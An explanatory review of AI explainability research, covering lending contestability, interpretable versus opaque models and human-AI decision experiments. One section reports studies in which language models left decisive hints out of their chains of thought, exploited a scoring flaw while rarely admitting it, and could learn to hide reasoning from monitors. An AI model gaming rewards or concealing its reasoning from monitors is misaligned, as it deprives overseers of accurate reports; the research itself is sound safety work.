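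These results also matter outside lending. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took near-zero Shapley values as a sign that certain entry criteria did not affect patients' survival. That conclusion may be true, but it does not follow from the Shapley values.

They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. For the refused applicant, a few runs with her debt at 4 and her income at 3, 4 and 8 would show that a modest rise in income wouldn't help but a very large one would be enough. The answers will be true of the model, but with hundreds of inputs nobody can try every combination, so someone still has to choose which changes to test.

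### Evidence that a decision was wrong

Huang and Grote separate recourse, which helps people get a better decision in future, from contestability, which gives them grounds for demanding that a past decision be revoked. A customer who thinks the bank has made a mistake wants to contest the decision, but counterfactuals are better suited to recourse. Suppose the applicant owes 2, but the bank's records show 4. The bank could truthfully tell her that an income of 8 would have been enough, which would teach her nothing about the error, or that a debt of 2 would have been enough, in which case she could reply that this is what she owes. Whether she discovers the error depends on which counterfactual the bank sends. Huang and Grote consider counterfactuals an inefficient way to find such errors, and suggest letting people try a limited number of their own changes on the model.

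Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, consider what a bank customer could prove by combining an explanation with common sense. They count a decision as wrong if it breaks the bank's own policy, such as lending to anyone whose chance of repaying is above a certain level. They conclude that popular explanation methods can show at most that the model makes an error on some case similar to the customer's, not that it is wrong about her.

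A customer with an income of 2 and a debt of 2.1, for example, scores −0.2, and the bank refuses her. A counterfactual shows that the bank would have approved her with a debt of 2. She objects that €1,000 of debt cannot make the difference between a good customer and a bad one. If she is right, the bank is wrong about one of the two cases, but perhaps it should have refused both.

LIME provides even weaker grounds. If it shows that a higher income lowers the estimated chance of repayment, contrary to common sense, then the model's estimate is wrong for some inputs near the customer's, but the error may be too small to change anyone's decision. Freiesleben and colleagues prove a similar limit for Anchors, a method that looks for facts that settle a decision whatever nearby values the other inputs take. In each case they assume that the customer's common sense is correct, which favours the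 explanation methods. It may be reasonable, for instance, to treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently, because only the 18-year-old can legally take out a loan.

Their theorems do not cover SHAP, though they dismiss one variant in a footnote because it relies on the model's predictions for people very unlike the customer. The results of Bilodeau and colleagues are a better reason to doubt that SHAP would be any more useful to her. An error in a similar case does not justify reversing a decision, but it could persuade a bank to review the file. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that explanations can be a starting point.

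They think a customer needs other kinds of evidence to overturn a decision. She might show that equally good models disagree about her. Suppose the bank trains 100 such models, and 70 refuse her while 30 approve her. Either the 70 or the 30 are wrong about her, so a model picked at random had at least a 30 per cent chance of getting her case wrong. This is a fair criticism of how the bank chose its model, but it does not give the chance that her refusal was a mistake.

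Wrong data is a simpler ground. If the applicant proves that she owes 2, not 4, the bank can run the model again and approve her. Freiesleben and colleagues want banks to show people the data used about them and let them try other values, so that they can spot such errors. A person may also have relevant information that the model has no input for, so someone in the organisation has to weigh it. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a student accused of cheating who produces her drafts and handwritten notes. None of these grounds requires anyone to explain how the model works.

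### Reasons written by language models

Language models can explain their answers in plain words. Many now write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning that comes before the answer. Because it comes first, it may help produce the answer, but it may also be a rationalisation of an answer the model would have given anyway.

Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested models' explanations much as Nisbett and Wilson tested shoppers', by changing one detail and checking whether the stated reasons included it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, or the answer itself in code attached to the question. When a model switched to the suggested answer after they added the hint, the researchers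 checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged using it.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the models were not omitting it to save space. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on tasks where a flaw in the scoring gave full marks for wrong answers. The model learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in most of these tasks it mentioned doing so in fewer than 2 per cent of its chains of thought.

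Both models date from early 2025, so the rates may differ for newer ones. The design also shares a limitation with the stocking study, because the researchers picked influences that a model had little reason to mention. The results show that a chain of thought can leave out the decisive factor, but they don't establish that it usually does.

### An addition traced inside Claude

Researchers can sometimes compare a model's account with the calculation inside it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a stand-in for parts of the network, with units that more often correspond to something a person can name, and traced which units affected which. They then strengthened or suppressed some of those units in the real model to check whether the output changed as expected.

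The researchers found that Claude added 36 and 59 by running two calculations side by side. One estimated the rough size of the total, and the other worked out from the 6 and the 9 that the last digit had to be 5. Together they gave 95. But when asked how it had got the answer, Claude described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens.

Claude's account justifies the answer well, since anyone who follows those steps will get 95, but it is wrong about what happened inside the network. The model was trained on many descriptions of how people add, and it seems to have learned to add and to repeat those descriptions as two separate skills. The doctors Harries studied may have done something similar when they described their prescribing partly in terms of how doctors ought to decide.

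Tracing is the most direct test of an explanation, but it is slow and often fails. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Tracing also relies on a readable approximation of the real network, so the trace may omit something. Banks could not currently attach such a trace to every application they refuse.

### Teaching a model to report its weights

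Some models can report accurately on how they make choices. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) used a design much like that of the study in which people chose between homes and then rated what had mattered to them. They trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, on example choices between options such as flats, loans and holidays. The choices followed weights the researchers picked at random. For instance, quiet surroundings might count for more than natural light. The training examples never stated these weights.

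The models learned to choose according to the weights, and when the researchers asked how much each attribute mattered, the models' answers matched the weights well. The weights were random, so the models could not have worked out the answers from common sense. Further training on reporting weights correctly made the reports more accurate, even for choices the models had not been trained to make.

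This result is more encouraging than the addition example, but it concerns a narrow kind of decision. As in Morris and colleagues' study of people, the researchers named the attributes and asked only about those. This kind of training also needs correct answers, which researchers have only when they set the weights themselves or infer them from many decisions.

### What an incomplete chain of thought can reveal

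A chain of thought can be useful even if it leaves things out. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reasoning that rationalises an answer from reasoning that the model needs to reach it. A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down, but if a task takes many steps, it may have to write some of them out, much as a person needs paper for a long multiplication. When the researchers repeated earlier hint experiments with harder hints, the models revealed in their reasoning that they were using the hints. The models could learn to hide this, but only with considerable help, such as detailed instructions written by people.

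The research organisation METR reached a similar conclusion in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). METR gave models clues that were too complicated to use without written working, and the models nearly always showed that working. Chains of thought are therefore useful to an organisation that wants to catch a model planning something elaborate, such as a fraud with several stages. They may become less useful, since OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor.

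A refused loan is closer to the simple hint, because a language model does not need several written steps to be influenced by a foreign name or a postcode in a poor area. Its reasoning could discuss income and debt at length without mentioning the name or postcode that changed the decision. To find out whether the postcode mattered, a bank should change only the postcode, resubmit the application several times because the outputs vary, and count the approvals.

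## Comparisons of opaque and interpretable models

If the bank's model were interpretable, people could find out whether the postcode mattered by checking whether it was in the formula, instead of resubmitting applications. But the bank might have to give up some accuracy or profit.

### A rule that asthma protects patients

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could help hospitals decide which pneumonia patients to admit. A model would predict each patient's risk of dying, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, safer.

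Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of a patient's details into a probability. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen one who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. On a second dataset, the networks led by only about 0.02.

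The project nevertheless chose logistic regression for use on patients. Another program in the study had learned readable rules, including one that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than average. Caruana (2017) adds in *Transparent ML* that people with asthma also tend to seek help sooner. A hospital that used the rule to decide on admissions would have sent these patients home without the care that had lowered their death rate.

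The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned the asthma rule, though nobody found it inside one. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without asthmatic patients. They were more worried about similar patterns that the rule program had missed. For instance, if doctors had treated pregnant women aggressively, a network might have learned that these patients were at low risk. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could see the weight and change it.

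A standard accuracy test would not have exposed the problem. Asthmatic patients in the test data had also gone to intensive care and mostly survived, so a model scored better by rating them low-risk. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) points out that the same model can suit a health insurer but need repair before doctors use it. The insurer wants to know who will die with the usual care, whereas the hospital needs to know who would die without it. Some of the networks' lead may therefore have come from patterns that a hospital should not use. But rejecting the networks was risky too, because if their lead on the first dataset was mostly genuine, a hospital using logistic regression would have sent home some patients it would have admitted using a network.

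Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model to the second dataset, which covered 14,199 patients and 46 inputs:

log odds of death = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + g₁(age, cancer) + …

Each function is a graph of how one input, or a pair of inputs, changes the risk. The software learns each graph's shape from the data, so the risk can stay flat until the age of 50 and then climb. The log odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of dying to the chance of surviving. A total of −2.2 means a risk of 10 per cent. Adding one point, which is roughly the effect of a fever above 41.5°C, raises the risk to 23 per cent.

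The additive model had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for boosted trees, an opaque method that adds up many small decision trees. The comparison did not include a neural network, but the additive model's lead over logistic regression was nearly as large as the networks' lead in the 1990s.

The asthma graph showed that asthma lowered the predicted risk, as was already known. Other graphs showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, which nobody had noticed in the original project. Doctors can delete or redraw such a graph, but redrawing it takes judgement because the data do not show how dangerous asthma is without intensive care. Deleting it may not be enough, since other inputs, such as wheezing, could partly reproduce the same pattern.

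Additive models become harder to read as they grow. Caruana and colleagues used the same method with 3,956 inputs to predict which patients would soon return to hospital. The model was practically as accurate as boosted trees, but it had more than 4,000 graphs, too many for anyone to inspect at once. The researchers therefore sorted the graphs by how much each added to a particular patient's risk, and usually fewer than 100 mattered for that patient. This explains a single prediction exactly, but a dangerous pattern could remain in a graph that nobody has looked at.

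### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Many researchers expect a model to become less accurate as it becomes easier to interpret. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, still describes this as the general tendency. Rudin says it is a myth that accuracy must be traded for interpretability, and argues that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. She criticises a chart from DARPA, the American defence research agency, that shows accuracy falling smoothly as models become easier to explain. The chart is not based on data, and its axes have no units.

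Her claim mainly concerns structured data with meaningful features, such as columns for income and debt. She found that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on such data once it has been carefully prepared. In her work predicting electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by reading its models to find errors in the data and false assumptions, then preparing the data again. Comparisons on fixed datasets leave out this benefit, though one project cannot show how common it is.

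Rudin's best-known example is a replacement for COMPAS, the software that predicts whether people will be arrested again. The replacement predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County in Florida, these three rules were about as accurate as COMPAS with its 130 or more items. However, the comparison is weak evidence about neural networks, because COMPAS is opaque because its owner keeps it secret. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks it would be interpretable if it were published.

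An algorithm named CORELS produced the three rules. It looks for the list of rules that minimises

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ · number of rules

If λ, the penalty for each rule, is 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only when the rule cuts the error by at least one percentage point. An organisation can therefore decide in advance how much accuracy to give up for a shorter list. Finding the best list can be computationally very hard, although CORELS needed less than a minute for the Florida data. Building interpretable models also takes expertise that many organisations lack. Rudin considers the effort worthwhile for high-stakes decisions, because a flawed model costs more than an analyst's time.

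She discusses two possible legal requirements. The stricter one would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The weaker one would make organisations that introduce a black box report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A manager can ask a vendor for that comparison without waiting for a law, and a vendor who has never tried an interpretable model has no basis for claiming that a black box is necessary.

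Rudin, whose work includes financial risk, writes that she has never seen a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box. Research on lending gives some reason to doubt this. Gilson (2022) reports in *Trust but Verify* that Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford, working with the research centre FinRegLab, found that complex models predicted default better. The complex models' predictions were also more equal across demographic groups, which surprised Blattner. By contrast, INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* cites a simple model of loan default whose accuracy was less than 1 per cent below a black box's. The difference may depend on the data, since lenders traditionally use a few dozen variables, while an AI model may use more than 600.

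### Why a simple model may be among the good ones

Predictive multiplicity, in which equally accurate models disagree about individuals, also has an advantage, because the bank may be able to choose a readable model without losing accuracy. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) defines the "Rashomon set" as all the models whose error on the training data is below some threshold, usually slightly above the best model's error. If the best lending model gets 10 per cent of cases wrong and the bank will tolerate another half a percentage point, the set contains every model that gets up to 10.5 per cent wrong. Researchers have proved that, under weak assumptions, a large Rashomon set must contain a simple model.

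A simple model can be almost as accurate as a complex one. Suppose a scorecard and a neural network assess 1,000 loan applicants and disagree about 60 of them. Neither model is reliable in these cases, because some customers fail to repay after a divorce or job loss that no application could have mentioned. If the network is right about 33 and the scorecard about 27, the network is only 0.6 percentage points more accurate across all 1,000 applicants.

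*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) concludes that there is often no excuse for still using black boxes. The theorem supports a narrower conclusion, because it applies only where the set is large. If an outcome depends on a complicated combination of inputs and little on chance, every simple model may fall outside the set. The theorem also does not guarantee that an analyst will find the simple model, or that the model will be simple enough for people to read.

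### Comparisons across many datasets

In 2023, François Candelon, Theodoros Evgeniou and David Martens published a comparison, written for managers, of opaque and explainable models. Their main result, as summarised in INSEAD's *AI Can Be Both Accurate and Transparent* (2023), was that on nearly 100 datasets, companies could have used a more explainable model 70 per cent of the time without losing accuracy.

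That figure is misleading. In the underlying 2022 study, the best opaque model beat the best interpretable one on 69 per cent of the 90 datasets. Most of the differences were small, so the claim is defensible only if a small loss counts as none. On a few datasets the loss was very large, and on a few others the interpretable models were clearly better. The study counted a model as interpretable only if it had at most seven rules, coefficients or decision-tree end points, so Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model, with 56 graphs, would not have qualified.

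The three researchers' advice to try a simple model first and use it as a benchmark is better supported than their percentage. They also suggest that simple models tend to do well on noisy data. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a similar result from 16 pharmaceutical tasks, in which the interpretable models were only slightly less accurate than the opaque ones.

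The choice of interpretable model matters too. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 tables of data. Symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, and explainable boosting machines, which are additive models like the one for pneumonia, were best at predicting quantities such as prices. Methods that force a model to stay very small took much longer to train. These results do not show how much accuracy a company would lose by rejecting opaque models.

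*TabArena*, a public ranking of models for tabular data that began in 2025, includes explainable boosting machines alongside opaque models. It uses Elo ratings, which come from chess and depend on how often one model beats another. Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, a third-party copy of the ranking, puts explainable boosting machines about 160 points below LightGBM, a popular version of boosted trees. The standard Elo formula turns this gap into an expected share of wins:

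1 / (1 + 10^(160/400)) = 0.28

An explainable boosting machine should therefore beat LightGBM on more than a quarter of tables. But as evaluma's *Distance from the Best* explains, Elo measures how often a model wins, not by how much. LightGBM scores a win even if it gets 90.1 per cent of cases right and its rival gets 90.0.

The 2022 study used random forests, support vector machines and small neural networks as its black boxes. Companies and researchers have since developed foundation models for tables, which are large neural networks trained in advance on many other tables. A bank typically gives such a model its past cases along with the new application, so each decision can depend on all of those cases as well as on the network's weights. This makes these models even harder to follow than a network the bank has trained itself.

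TabArena found that foundation models excel on smaller datasets, while boosted trees remain strong overall. *Tabular Models Benchmark* (Kalelioğlu, 2026), published by the industry site AIMultiple, used Elo ratings to compare 13 models on 19 datasets. Logistic regression scored 554, slightly above XGBoost, another version of boosted trees, which scored 527. The foundation model TabPFN-3.5 scored 1,363, and LimiX-2 scored 1,503. These ratings imply that logistic regression should beat TabPFN-3.5 on about one table in 100, though 19 datasets are too few to measure this precisely. The low rating of boosted trees also fits poorly with their strong results in TabArena, so the exact order may depend on how each benchmark set up its models.

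In an earlier edition from AIMultiple, logistic regression was competitive on small tables with only numbers, but did much worse on small tables that also contained categories. Loan applications usually contain both numbers, such as income, and categories, such as occupation.

These results weaken the old advice to prefer simple models when data are scarce. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes additive models as competitive with neural networks on tables, particularly small ones, except where the outcome depends on combinations of many inputs. But foundation models also do best on small tables. Interpretable models are improving as well. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network designed to be readable. In its developers' own tests, it beat other interpretable models on nearly all datasets and matched the black boxes on two. A bank should therefore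 compare a good additive model with a foundation model on its own past loans, since it cannot learn from the 2023 percentage or a public ranking how many more customers it would misjudge.

### Pictures, speech and text

All these comparisons used tables, whose columns usually mean something on their own, whereas a single pixel in a photograph means little by itself. Moving a shoe slightly to the left in a picture changes many of the pixels, although it is still the same shoe. An additive model with one graph per pixel can't handle this, because a dark pixel indicates a heel only if its neighbours form the right pattern. Similarly, a spoken word produces different measurements when someone says it faster or at a higher pitch, and the effect of the word "not" depends on its position in a written sentence. Neural networks do well on such data because their layers build useful features from the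 raw input.

INSEAD Knowledge accepts that a black box may sometimes be the only feasible option for applications such as face recognition and chatbots. Rudin agrees that images are harder, but thinks that designers can make a network partly interpretable without losing accuracy. *Interpretable Machine Learning* describes networks that classify a picture by comparing it with earlier cases and are as accurate as ordinary ones. With such a network, a doctor could see which earlier scan a new one resembled, and might notice that the resemblance was irrelevant. Rudin mentions a network that had picked up on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which referred to the equipment rather than the patient's condition. But the earlier scan does not explain why the network rates the two as similar, because the network compares them using features it has learned.

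An organisation can also limit the opaque model to reading the input. A bank might use a neural network to extract the income from a photographed payslip, then use a simple scorecard to decide on the loan. An officer can check the income against the payslip without knowing how the network extracted it. This works only if a person can verify the network's output.

### What a one-sentence rule costs

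In *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting*, Zhang (2025) estimated what interpretability would cost an electronics retailer. In 2003, the retailer mailed a $10 coupon to a random half of 176,961 households. Zhang used the results to compare what the retailer would have earned by choosing households with a neural network and with a rule that a sales assistant could explain in one sentence.

Because the retailer mailed coupons to households at random, Zhang could estimate what a mailing rule that the retailer never used would have earned. The estimate is the average profit across households whose treatment matched the rule, meaning those that the rule would mail and that received a coupon, and those that it would not mail and that received none. Zhang assumed a profit margin of 45 per cent and a mailing cost of 37 cents, so a coupon was worth sending if it raised a household's spending by more than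 82 cents (0.37 divided by 0.45).

To build the rule, Zhang turned roughly 150 facts about past purchases into clauses such as "has high spending in spring". Even 50 facts with three clauses each would allow 243 million three-clause rules, so the software found the best single clause, kept it, and then added the best second and third. This shortcut may miss the most profitable rule, in which case the result overstates the profit lost by using a one-sentence rule.

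Under the resulting rule, customers receive a coupon if they bought at least two items over the last two Christmases but spent less than $200 in spring over the same two years. The lower-spending half of those who bought something during the previous year's holiday promotion also receive one. Zhang tested the rule on the 20% of households held back from training.

| How the retailer chooses whom to mail | Profit per customer |
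|---|---|
| Best neural network | $3.03 |
| One-sentence rule learned from the data | $2.80 |
| Causal forest, another opaque method | $2.78 |
| One-sentence rule distilled from a neural network | $2.59 |
| Mail everyone | $2.42 |

The rule learned from the data earned 23 cents less per customer than the best network, or 7.5 per cent of the profit. Zhang calls this the cost of explanation but reports that the difference is not statistically significant. The two profit estimates have standard errors of 27 and 24 cents, so the true cost could be zero or much more than 23 cents.

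The network and the rule would each select about 18 per cent of customers for a coupon mailing, but only 6.3 per cent of customers would be on both lists. About two thirds of the customers the network would choose therefore get nothing under the rule, although total profit is similar. The retailer can tell these customers exactly why they were left out, but the rule does not show why the chosen customers respond to coupons. Zhang suggests that some are price-conscious holiday shoppers and others have drifted away from the store, which is plausible but untested.

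A company that already has a black box might prefer to distil it into a sentence by finding the rule that best imitates it. Zhang argues against this because the imitation also copies the network's mistakes, whereas a rule learned directly from the data is chosen for profit. The direct rule earned 21 cents more, but the comparison was uneven. Zhang learned the direct rule from 80 per cent of the households, but for the distilled rule trained the network on 40 per cent and fitted the rule on another 40 per cent. In the 2022 study of 90 datasets, however, simple models trained on a black box's predictions were slightly more accurate on average than those trained on the original data, perhaps because the black box had filtered out some noise. A company can try both methods and keep the rule that earns more on customers held back for testing.

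Zhang also compares the cost of explanation with possible fines under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. With 10 million customers, a loss of 23 cents on each comes to $2.3 million. A 10 per cent chance of a $20 million fine gives an expected fine of $2 million, so a company that cared only about this month's profit would keep the black box. But the 10 per cent is an assumption, and above 11.5 per cent the expected fine would exceed the cost of explanation. The loss is also for one month, while the fine might cover years of mailings. If the retailer ran such a campaign every month, it would lose $27.6 million a year. Lawyers disagree about what kind of explanation the law requires.

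The estimate comes from one retailer and one campaign, and counts only sales in December 2003. It leaves out any goodwill from customers who understand why they got no coupon, and any harm if competitors use the published rule to identify profitable customers. Zhang thinks the rule did well partly because customers responded fairly similarly to the coupon, and expects black boxes to have a larger advantage where responses vary more or companies have more data.

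## Experiments with people who receive AI advice and explanations

Many organisations leave the final decision to a person who sees the model's output. A readable model or a good explanation improves decisions there only if it changes what that person does. In the usual experiment, researchers give the same cases to several groups of people. One group decides alone, another sees the AI's advice, and another sees the advice with an explanation. The researchers then score each group separately on the cases where the AI was right and those where it was wrong.

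The separate scores matter because an explanation can simply make people agree with the AI more often. Suppose loan officers judge 100 applications, and the AI is right on 80 of them.

| Officers see | Correct when the AI is right (80) | Correct when the AI is wrong (20) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 72 | 10 | 82 |
| Advice and explanation | 76 | 6 | 82 |

The explanation makes people less likely to reject AI advice when it is right (underreliance) but more likely to follow it when it is wrong (overreliance), and overall accuracy does not change. A researcher who tested only the 80 cases in which the advice was right would report that explanations raised accuracy from 90 to 95 per cent. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* has this weakness because it used only such cases.

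A fair assessment also compares the pair's total with what the officers and the AI would each get right alone. If the officers would get 75 right and the AI 80, the pair's 82 is better than both, which researchers call complementary performance, or synergy. A pair that does better than only the officers is still useful to a bank that must keep a person in charge, but any other bank would get more decisions right by letting the AI decide alone.

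*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight earlier studies in which AI explanations seemed to help people, but the person and the AI together never outperformed the AI alone. In one study, people working alone spotted fake hotel reviews only 51 per cent of the time. They reached 75 per cent with the AI's help, but the AI alone reached 87 per cent.

### A mistake in plain sight

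*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people catch more of a model's mistakes when they can see how it works. In four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a simple formula that used either two or eight facts about each flat. Some saw the predictions and the formula, including the $350,000 it added for each bathroom, while others saw only the same predictions.

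People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing what it would predict, so they understood it. But they followed it no more closely than people who had the eight-fact formula as a black box, even though following it would have made their estimates more accurate.

The formula's price for an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms was far too high. Surprisingly, people who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who could not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found the same result when they repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and prices typical of the whole country.

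The formula probably gave people too much to look at, so they overlooked the odd flat. When the researchers added a note saying that a flat was unusual, the difference almost disappeared. People who saw the formula also corrected it better in an experiment where they gave their own estimates before learning there was a model. Either measure would be cheap for an organisation to copy.

The apparent conflict between these results and the pneumonia research may come from a difference in task. Caruana and colleagues discovered dangerous patterns by reading a model to look for faults before anyone used it on patients, while the people in this experiment were trying to price a flat. A bank that pays for an interpretable model may therefore benefit more from having an analyst inspect it before use than from showing it to every loan officer.

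### Agreement with wrong advice

Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other and explanations had a better chance to help. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI displayed its confidence in each answer. For some groups, the researchers also used LIME to find and highlight the words in a review that had most influenced the AI.

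On the beer reviews, the AI alone was right 84 per cent of the time and people alone 82 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89 per cent. Those who also saw an explanation of the answer reached 88 per cent, which was not significantly different from the result without an explanation.

On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For the logic questions, the researchers had written a plausible argument for every wrong option, so the AI's wrong advice came with one. But on the book reviews, explanations helped people when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see those mistakes anyway and learned to rely on the AI less.

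The researchers also had the AI explain the alternative answer whenever it was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but they still had to find the right answer themselves, and their overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

Medical training did not solve the problem either. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written case descriptions. Some of the AI predictions came from models the researchers had deliberately biased. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without.

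According to Patient Safety Learning's summary of the study (2023), a standard model with explanations raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over the clinicians' baseline. Biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not reduce the harm, even though they exposed the fault. They highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

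When LIME highlighted the snow, it led most of the students in Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment to distrust the husky classifier. But those students had studied machine learning, and the researchers asked them whether they trusted the model. The clinicians were diagnosing a patient, and may not have known that a highlight in the wrong place is a sign that the model may be unreliable.

Explanations of sound advice may add little as well. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent when they saw the AI's prediction. Adding a saliency map raised it to 88.5 per cent, but this further gain was not significant.

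### People, AI and the better of the two

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare different tasks, it converts each result into Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

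People with AI did considerably better than people alone (average g = 0.64), but worse than the people or the AI, whichever did better alone (average g = −0.23). On the test with a standard deviation of 10, people with AI would score 6.4 points higher than people alone and 2.3 points lower than the better of people alone and AI alone.

The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. The pair usually outperformed both the person alone and the AI alone when people were more accurate than the AI (g = 0.46), but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from another team's experiments, on which the AI was equally accurate.

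| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This is awkward for organisations, which have most reason to buy an AI system when it outperforms their staff. A human reviewer is then more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one than to correct a wrong one, at least if answers are judged only on accuracy.

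Neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence made a significant difference to how well the pairs did, but the type of task did. Pairs lost accuracy on tasks that required a choice between fixed options, such as approving or refusing a loan, and did better on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or a picture. The gain on creative tasks could be due to chance, though the difference between the two types of task was significant.

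The comparison is somewhat biased against pairs. It assumes the organisation knows in advance whether the person or the AI would do better, and if they are nearly equal, the standard is whichever happened to do better in the experiment. In more than 95 per cent of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which is only one way to combine them. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, note that synergy is well documented when a statistical rule combines independent judgements. This is the aggregated structure that Shrestha and colleagues described, and it works only if the officer reaches a judgement before seeing the AI's answer.

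### Language models that argue well

Most of this research predates the widespread use of language models, which can write a persuasive argument for a wrong answer as fluently as for a right one. *Expertise is what separates help from trap*, a blog post by the medical technology vendor RT Medical, describes an experiment by Taehee Lee and colleagues in Seoul, which the journal Radiology published in August 2026. Ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases, first alone and then with a language model that suggested diagnoses and gave its reasons. The help came at random from either a model based on GPT-5, which was right in 76 per cent of cases, or GPT-4o, which was right in 27 per cent.

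Better reasoning made readers less likely to reject a correct diagnosis, but also more likely to accept a wrong one (odds ratio 1.71). An odds ratio of that size would raise a 50 per cent chance of accepting a wrong diagnosis to 63 per cent. Expertise in the type of scan made readers less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis (odds ratio 0.54), which would lower a 50 per cent chance to 35 per cent.

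Lee and colleagues conclude that explanations benefit people who can appraise them critically. That is plausible, but the experiment, as RT Medical describes it, supports a narrower claim. Every reader who had help saw the model's reasons, so the experiment did not test how readers would do with the diagnosis alone. The researchers also could not assign expertise at random, and with ten readers it is hard to separate the effect of expertise from that of other differences between them.

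RT Medical advises radiologists to record their own diagnosis before consulting the model. The experiment did not test this, though readers who were more confident in their own diagnosis accepted fewer wrong suggestions. The flat-price experiments provide some independent support, because people corrected the visible formula better after committing to their own estimates.

### Automating only the confident cases

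An organisation could also keep people out of cases the AI handles better alone. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested this with fact-checking in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised January 2026). GPT-4o, without internet access, estimated the probability that each of thousands of statements based on Wikipedia was true. The researchers calibrated the estimates so that, for example, about 80 per cent of the statements with an estimate of 80 per cent were true. Participants could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer.

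A calibrated probability p also shows how accurate the AI would be on its own. If it marks as true everything above 50 per cent and as false everything below, its accuracy on statements with that probability is

max(p, 1 − p)

The AI will be correct on about 90 per cent of the statements it rates at 0.9 or 0.1, and on about half of those it rates at 0.5.

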